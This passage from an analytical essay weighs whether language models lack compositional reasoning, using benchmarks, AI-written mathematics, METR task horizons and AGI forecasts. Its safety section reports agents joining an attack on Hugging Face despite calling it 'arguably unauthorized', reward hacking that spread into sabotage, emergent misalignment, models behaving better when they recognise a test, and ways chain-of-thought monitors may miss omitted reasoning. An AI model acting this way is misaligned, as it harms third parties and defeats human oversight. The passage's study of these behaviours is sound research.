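The benefit also appears in more realistic mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on pairs improved accuracy on chains of three:

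| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

A problem with three parts is longer than one with two, so some of this gain could be length generalisation. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length generalisation from skill composition. Their models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic operations, and the researchers recorded the structure of every solution. After reinforcement learning, the models could use more numbers than in training, and solution structures that had not appeared there. They still had trouble when most of the calculation was on the right, as in 20 − (3 × (9 − 5)). This may be because a model that writes such an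 expression from left to right has to commit to "20 −" before it has written the rest.

These experiments concern the learning sense of "lack". Models with the same architecture succeeded or failed depending on what they were trained on. People also practise combining skills, so needing some training doesn't by itself show that a model lacks an ability. The relevant test is whether training on some combinations carries over to others, and in most of these experiments it did, though with gaps.

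### Puzzles with several interacting rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Chollet's puzzles, designed ARC-AGI-2 to make solvers find several rules that affect one another. In an invented example, every shape moves to the wall of its own colour, but hollow shapes change colour first. A solver who finds both rules but applies them in the wrong order will put the hollow shapes in the wrong place. Each puzzle is different, so a solver cannot reuse an earlier answer.

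The foundation's figures show scores on this test rising from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. If GPT-5.6 Sol is a transformer, as almost all language models are, *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* wrongly attributed low scores on the test to the architecture.

The rise in scores does not show how models gained the ability. The foundation does not publish its test puzzles, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but developers can train them on any number of similar puzzles. Such training can greatly improve scores, as it did on Compositional-ARC. A high score after extensive training still shows that a model can find and combine rules in new puzzles of that type, but it is much weaker evidence of efficient learning, which Chollet originally wanted to measure.

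### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes practice on earlier puzzles less useful. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover by trial what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The best language model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

This low starting score is good evidence for the sceptics, because models that had become good at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle did not automatically become good at another. But the games also require exploration, memory and planning, so a model may fail at them even if it can combine rules.

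The score then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation reported both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and uses the lower one to compare Astra with other models.

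The two scores are for the same model, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from the harness, the software around the model. A long game produces more information than a model can easily track, so what the harness keeps or discards affects how well the model plays. Better context management does not supply the rules of a game, so the higher score suggests that Astra could work out the rules of nearly all the games, but did not do so reliably without help managing its memory. If the claim is about the model alone, 62.7% is a fair figure to use, but even that is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot handle new rules at all.

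### Hard mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

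The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems instead of 50. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved the rest would have scored 58%.

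FrontierMath is better evidence than GSM8K that a model can carry out long, unfamiliar arguments, but it doesn't separate compositional ability from mathematical knowledge. A model might do well because it knows more mathematics than any one person, because it combines methods in new ways, or both. It could also reach a correct final answer through an incorrect argument.

### The 722 manuscripts

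On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, many on questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

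Proofs of open problems could be unusually strong evidence of recombination if they are correct, because there should be no published answer to remember. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated manuscripts have a proof in Lean. For these results, it is still necessary to check whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new and interesting.

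The other 58% or so depend on ordinary checking, which had barely begun when OpenAI released them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two others that relied on it. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error.

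Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The most famous claims need particular care, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question in theoretical computer science) and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times Australia reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims and that the independent group advising OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

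Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand a paper about one of his favourite problems. An unreadable proof may still be valid, and Lean can check it if someone formalises it. But it is hard for other mathematicians to reuse its ideas and to tell whether it combines known methods or introduces a new one.

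A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of these problems did not know about. The search was useful, but GPT-5 had not produced the proofs itself. Lean would not have revealed this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where it came from.

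A similar question applies to the same model's best-known result. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find it, with another 17 for formalisation and checking, according to Mint. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, Information Age reports. If the allegation is true, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find an approach for itself.

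Despite these doubts, it is unlikely that so many checked proofs are all rediscoveries. Each formalised proof is a long chain of steps that must fit together exactly, and it applies rules to objects in arrangements that may be new to the model. A system that could only repeat familiar combinations would not produce hundreds of such proofs. The results are therefore strong evidence that the model does not lack these abilities in either of the first two senses, at least if "the model" can include whatever software OpenAI used. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work was done by people or other programs.

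The manuscripts contain much less information about reliability. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem the model can't solve, or whether the failures have something in common.

### What sceptics can still argue

Sceptics can accept these successes and still point to a long record of mistakes on easier problems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman, collects many studies of such mistakes. It is a useful guide to where models go wrong, but it explicitly does not try to settle whether they reason as people do. A collection of failures cannot settle that, because it does not show how often models fail or whether newer models still make the same mistakes. GSM-Symbolic illustrates both problems.

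A language model's success on hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones. Even a very capable model can break a simple rule, as a sign error in a research manuscript shows. Solving a research problem is good evidence that a person can do school arithmetic with an irrelevant clause in it, but it is weaker evidence for a language model, because developers may have trained the model far more heavily on one kind of problem than on the other.

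Sceptics can also object that developers had time to prepare for each test before their models succeeded. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of general ability, and the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 support the objection. It is less convincing for the formalised proofs, since OpenAI could not have trained the model on answers that nobody had. The objection also changes the claim from models being unable to learn rules to models learning them inefficiently, since they need practice on each new type of problem before they can solve new examples of it. That inefficiency counts against them mainly under definitions like Chollet's.

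## What a gap would mean for forecasts

A model that needs practice on every new type of problem might still learn to do most work eventually. How soon it does so depends on whether the amount of practice it needs stays the same, falls as models improve, or matters less because tools do the difficult part. Critics who say transformers lack an ability therefore have to predict how the gap will change before their claim implies anything about dates.

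### Three ways a gap could develop

| Possibility | What it predicts | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed ceiling that scale cannot lift | Scores on problems that need the ability level off and stay there | Several generations of models fail at the same problem size | Larger models of the same design solve sizes that smaller ones could not |
| A cost in data and computing power that shrinks with scale | Failures move to longer and rarer problems | Newer models learn a new type of problem from fewer examples | The number of examples needed stays the same as models grow |
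| A gap in the bare model that tools fill | The whole system keeps improving even where the model alone does not | The same model does much better with tools or a better harness | Systems with suitable tools fail about as often as models without them |

Reasoning in a single forward pass is the ability most likely to have a fixed limit. On the railway-line puzzle, GPT-4o could trace five steps without writing anything, and GPT-5.4, a much newer model, could trace only seven. Models that write out their steps show no similar plateau on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3.

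GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's harness fits the view that tools can fill a gap. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with the harness, Astra also took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. That makes it hard to call Astra an inefficient learner within the game. But Chollet's measure also counts prior knowledge, so the result doesn't show that Astra learns efficiently once its earlier training is included.

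### Why composite abilities can appear suddenly

The three possibilities are harder to tell apart when a task needs several skills at once. Suppose a task needs five skills and a model fails the task if it fails at any one of them. If the errors are independent, they compound as they would in a chain of five steps.

| Accuracy on each skill | Accuracy on the task if errors are independent | Range if errors are not independent |
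|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0% to 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% to 90% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% to 98% |

Someone who tested only the whole task would see the model fail almost every time and then, a little later, mostly succeed, even though the separate skills had improved steadily throughout.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this in small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed large or small circles and triangles in red or blue. The researchers left some combinations out of training, including small blue triangles, which differed from every training image in at least two respects. The network got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but it kept making under-represented blue objects red. It learned the correct colour around the twentieth pass for combinations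 that differed from a training image in one respect, and around the fortieth for small blue triangles. The average of the scores for shape, size and colour rose smoothly, but their product jumped near the end of training.

They explain the jump with a simple model. If a network has a probability *p* of learning each skill in each time step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all *n* skills after *t* steps is

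P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance of having all five skills passes one half at step 204. With fifty skills, it passes one half at step 427, so ten times as many skills take only about twice as long. If learning worked like this, needing many skills would delay an ability much less than one might expect.

The formula assumes that the network learns each skill independently. Okawa and colleagues state this assumption and warn against applying their results directly to large models. If a model's errors all fall on the same difficult cases, it will do better on the whole task than the formula predicts. If the network learns one skill much later than the others, as it did with colour, it cannot do the whole task until it has learned that skill.

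The formula also assumes that combining the skills adds no difficulty. Pruthi's networks had learned every function but still got none of the new pairs right in a single pass. When Okawa's training images tied two properties together, the network drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training on missing combinations did not fix this. A forecaster should test both the separate skills and some combinations of them, because a score near zero on the whole task is weak evidence that success is far away, and high scores on the separate skills do not guarantee that it is close.

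### What task horizons measure

Much of the argument about dates concerns measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself.

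Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). If GPT-5 had made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

GPT-5's failures were more concentrated than that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting or repeated attempts can help with the mixed tasks but do little for the ones it always fails, which may need something the model has not learned.

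Many jobs require better than 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, GPT-5's two horizons imply a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. This extrapolates well beyond the reliable part of the curve, but it shows why people can disagree about whether the same model is ready to replace a worker. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar rate.

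When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so for several months the chart could not show whether progress was slowing down or speeding up.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

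The update also included tasks that need judgment, on which the models did much worse. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This pattern is some evidence against the claim that the missing ability is algebraic. Programming and formal mathematics depend on exact rules more than almost any other work, so a model that could not apply rules should find them especially hard, yet models have improved most in these fields. A critic can reply that these are also fields where programs can check the answers, both in training and in use, and that this checking may hide the gap. METR's trend cannot settle this, because the agents it tracks have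 tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates were still below half, though these tasks are far shorter than a working week.

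Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The trend in success rates over time is hard to interpret because staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue against extending METR's trend. He finds that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts imply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

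These results are evidence against using a test horizon to measure what agents can do in a job. They are weaker evidence of a fixed ceiling, since success at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months. The cause of the failures is also unclear. An agent may fail because it cannot combine steps, or because nobody told it something every employee knows.

### Forecasts that include a gap

Marcus expects progress to depend on new ideas as well as more computing power. In a 2026 New Year interview with Asia Economy, he said that artificial general intelligence is possible but will require a much closer integration of symbolic and neural methods and some ideas that nobody has had yet. He thought fears about jobs were exaggerated in the short term but expected AI to be replacing labour in earnest in 20 years.

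LeCun also thinks AI needs a different approach. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His 2023 argument about compounding errors implies that long tasks will remain out of reach unless models make fewer errors or learn to correct them. Models have done both to some extent, so the argument now supports that forecast only if this progress stops.

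The survey most often cited by sceptics accompanied a report from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

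In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus describes this as a survey that found language models "won't get us to AGI". That overstates the result, because someone who expected a modest change in training or architecture to be enough could also have answered "unlikely". The answer also provides no date for AGI, because it doesn't include an estimate of how long any missing ideas would take to find. The survey also predates most of the recent progress on unfamiliar problems.

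### Forecasts that extend a trend

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from measured trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies and assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the point when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This simple version of the forecast puts that point around May 2028.

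The group's full model allows for a long tail of difficult programming tasks that AI masters late. But the forecasters assume that AI will eventually master them all, because they consider it unrealistic that some would stay out of reach permanently. Their model can therefore represent a limitation that shrinks with scale, but not a fixed ceiling. This assumption is a reasonable judgment about the evidence, but the model's dates cannot be used to support it because they depend on it.

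*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) similarly suggests that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

Forecast timelines became much shorter after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. On the company's own index, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

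Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded that an AI system able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The evidence for this change is weak, given how much it moves the dates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). OpenAI's figures show no comparable doubling. The ixbt report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the company's progress since August 2025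 at 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024.

### How far apart the dates are

Larger panels give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047.

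Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the questions asked. The Institute's definition covers every such occupation and includes a limit on cost, and its dates allow for deliberate slowdowns, which the AI Futures Project leaves out. The Institute also finished its survey in May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But automating all white-collar work is close enough to the Institute's definition that wording cannot explain two decades of disagreement. The panel evidently expects the trends to slow down or matter less outside the tests.

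People who expect fast progress also disagree with each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to replace all human researchers will arrive in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Cautious forecasters have underestimated progress on tasks with checkable answers. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave them 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

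In its spring 2026 survey, the Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If a model had a 40-hour horizon at 50% and the same ratio between its two horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. That would be close to the eight hours the median expert expected by 2030, but the comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed.

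Optimists have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted a score of 85% on a standard set of programming problems by the end of August 2025. A commenter on LessWrong put the actual figure at about 75%. Another commenter read one of the scenario's curves as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the longest on METR's chart in April 2026 was 1.5 hours.

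*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their group raised this estimate to between 70% and 90% in August, after more data came in. It also admitted that the scenario had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. The forecasters graded themselves, but few others have published forecasts specific enough to grade.

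The same group was then too cautious. In August, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the group's forecast dates had already moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasts that change direction this often should have wide margins of error.

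METR's early forecast has done well on its chosen measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) predicted that agents would perform "a wide range of week-long tasks" if the trend continued for another two to four years. In METR's tests, agents reached tasks about a working week long in less than two years. Results from OpenAI and Epoch suggest that the range of such tasks is not yet wide, so the full prediction remains open.

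Marcus's central claims are harder to score. In 2012 he wrote that deep learning techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". This was a fair description of the networks of the time, but he didn't say how long it would stay true. Today's models can write formal proofs that a checker accepts, which is evidence against the claim if it is read as a permanent limit. Marcus can reply that a model with a proof checker is neurosymbolic, but he defines that term so broadly that almost no success would count against him. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are hard to score for a similar reason, because companies have already paused some training and forecasters could blame a missed date on the pauses.

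### From a theorem to a date

Getting a date from the theorems about a single forward pass takes several further assumptions. The limit must apply at the problem sizes that matter, whereas Chen's theorem applies only to impossibly long prompts. Models must be unable to get around the limit by writing out steps or using tools. Valuable work must depend on the problems that remain, and engineers must take a long time to find another design. This last assumption usually determines the date, and it can't be derived from any theorem about transformers.

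Trends make the difference between a ceiling and a cost especially important. Suppose a gap makes real tasks *k* times harder than test tasks of the same length, and the horizon doubles every *D* months. The gap then delays any given milestone by

delay = D × log₂ k

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap delays a forecast by one year and a hundredfold gap by two. With the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the delays are about two and four years. A large gap of constant size therefore does little to support a date of 2050. To justify that date from these measurements, a forecaster needs a reason to expect that growth will slow or stop, or that the gap will keep widening, as Naam believes it is.

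## What a gap would mean for safety

An AI system can do serious harm before it is generally intelligent. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation METR published in August. Marcus doesn't think such systems are very smart, but he called the incident alarming in a PBS interview (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, 2026).

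A gap in compositional ability could make a system more dangerous, because a system that combines its abilities unreliably may fail in situations that nobody tested. The gap could also make the system less dangerous, because one that combines its abilities well may do harmful things that no single ability would allow, and may be able to plan them without writing anything that people can read.

### Testing combinations

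Suppose a model has 50 skills and testers check each one. Those skills form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 combinations of three. If the model composes unreliably, passing the 50 separate tests is weak evidence that it will handle these combinations. For example, it might always ask before deleting a file when deletion is its only task, but delete one without asking while it tidies up some code. Marcus makes a related point that success on the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks can persuade people that a model has a general solution when it doesn't.

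One test can cover many combinations. A task that uses ten skills covers 120 combinations of three, so covering all 19,600 would take at least 164 such tasks. Software engineers use a similar method, combinatorial interaction testing, to find faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) discusses this work because the parts of a harness can also pass their own tests but fail together. The method is harder to apply to a language model because nobody can list all its skills and a combination that works in one wording may fail in another.

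A model that composes well creates a different problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden ability together when neither could reach it alone. Suppose one agent can read private files and the other can send data over the internet. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can, because leaking requires both abilities. This could not happen if every new ability required only one existing ability, because at least one of the agents could then reach alone anything they could reach together.

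*Runaway Reaction* (2026) treats a skill as a set of capabilities and considers every order in which an agent could use some or all of them without repeating any. A skill with three capabilities has 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 such sequences. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have 30 sequences if counted separately, but an agent that has both skills can use 1,956. Testing the skills separately would cover fewer than 2% of these.

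Most of the new sequences will be harmless, but neither proof shows how many are harmful. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated this for ClawHub, a public registry of add-on skills for AI agents. They found 651 skills that individually matched none of ten forbidden patterns, such as being able both to read files and to send data out. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% matched at least one pattern.

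A human reviewer, helped by two language models, checked a sample of 200 of those matches, and the results implied that only 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). With a further assumption about how the risks overlap, about 4% of pairs are risky, or 8,600 pairs in one registry. A scanner that examines one skill at a time would miss all of these pairs.

The researchers also tested whether agents would use a dangerous combination of skills. They directly asked three Claude models to download a program and run it, a common way to install malicious software, and gave them pairs of skills that together made this possible. Haiku 4.5 started in all 39 trials and went through both steps in 36 of them. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, agents complied most often when they had no add-on skills. Whether an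 agent was willing to comply therefore depended mainly on the model, although the installed skills affected what it could do.

Checking for known dangers is quick. The 651 skills form about 45.8 million combinations of three, but a checker only needs to examine the skills a particular user has installed. Wang and colleagues built one that takes less than a millisecond per installation, although it can find only the ten patterns that someone has written down.

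### Predicting which combinations will fail

Testers could save effort if they knew in advance which combinations a model would get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, try to predict this from the model's internal vectors, without running the combination. As in Smolensky's scheme, vectors at right angles do not interfere with each other, but vectors that point in similar directions can. Lu and colleagues therefore expect more errors when a task combines concepts with similar vectors. For a pair of concepts with vectors *a* and *b*, they rank combinations by

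similarity = |a · b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when the vectors are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line.

One of their tests used two-hop questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and included only those for which the model could state both facts correctly. They took one vector from the model's processing of "author of 1984" and another from "birthyear of George Orwell". They then measured how well the ranking put the questions the model got wrong ahead of the ones it got right. The score is roughly the share of real failures among the flagged questions, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking would score the same as the model's overall failure rate.

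| Model | Random ranking | Ranking by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The method helps only a little. In Llama the correlation between similarity and a correct answer was −0.21, so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation between individual questions. The method also requires subtracting the average vector for each type of question. Without that step, the ranking was slightly worse than random, at 0.778.

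The method also predicted which facts Llama 3.2-3B would fail to recall in each of ten languages, and it beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 further tests on two other models. In small transformers trained on SCAN, similarity usually predicted errors better than how often the words had appeared in training, separately or together.

A developer with a limited budget could use such a ranking to decide what to test first. But Lu and colleagues predicted wrong answers in fairly small open models, not harmful behaviour. Their ranking also identifies combinations that a model handles badly, whereas combining harmless skills into a harmful one is most dangerous when the model does it well. Testers could look instead at the combinations the model is predicted to handle well, but the angle between two vectors does not show whether a combination is harmful.

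### Rules of conduct in new situations

Developers train models to follow rules, such as staying within the task a user has authorised. A model that learned such a rule in general form would apply it even to unfamiliar tasks, but one that learned only what good behaviour looks like in the training examples might not.

Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found a clear case of the second kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways, including attempted sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. As with the noun phrases that Moisio and colleagues added to COGS, the narrowness came from the training data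 rather than from a limit of the architecture.

Teaching the rule explicitly can also help. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to read and reason about written principles against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. They tested the models in 26 sets of situations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, so the training carried over to most of the new situations. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which made covert actions less likely, so the rate in real use could be higher.

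Training can also generalise too widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions, not just a habit of writing bad code. A system that only matched surface patterns would be unlikely to respond so differently to the two sets of examples.

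In the Hugging Face attack, the system recognised that a general rule of conduct applied but did not obey it. Marcus told PBS that people can't just tell such agents not to steal credentials and expect them to understand, but in the same interview he read out a message in which the system described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". The attack went ahead anyway, so a better representation of the rule would not have been enough to prevent it.

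### Reading a model's written steps

If transformers are poor at chaining steps internally, as their critics argue, that makes them easier to oversee. A developer can run a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write out intermediate steps, because its upper layers can pass results back to the lower ones only through the text. On easier tasks, it may write out its steps even though it doesn't need to.

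The first reason matters more for safety because it doesn't depend on the model's habits. It applies best to harms that need long planning, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer. Monitoring has also been useful in practice, since models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Developers typically reward reasoning models only for their final answers, so the reasoning can include intentions that training has taught the model to leave out of its answers.

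Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand it, and the model may leave out incriminating steps. They also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. For example, an agent with control of a company's database could delete it with one short command.

The theorems about a single forward pass also provide less protection than they might seem to. In principle, a deep transformer can follow far more rearrangements of five balls without writing anything than the few steps GPT-5.4 could trace on the railway-line puzzle. The tasks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that models need to write out their steps largely because they have not been trained to work without them. Better training could therefore weaken this safeguard without any change to the architecture. Experiments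 with two-hop questions are also a poor guide to when a model must write out its steps, because success depended heavily on how the model had learned the facts.

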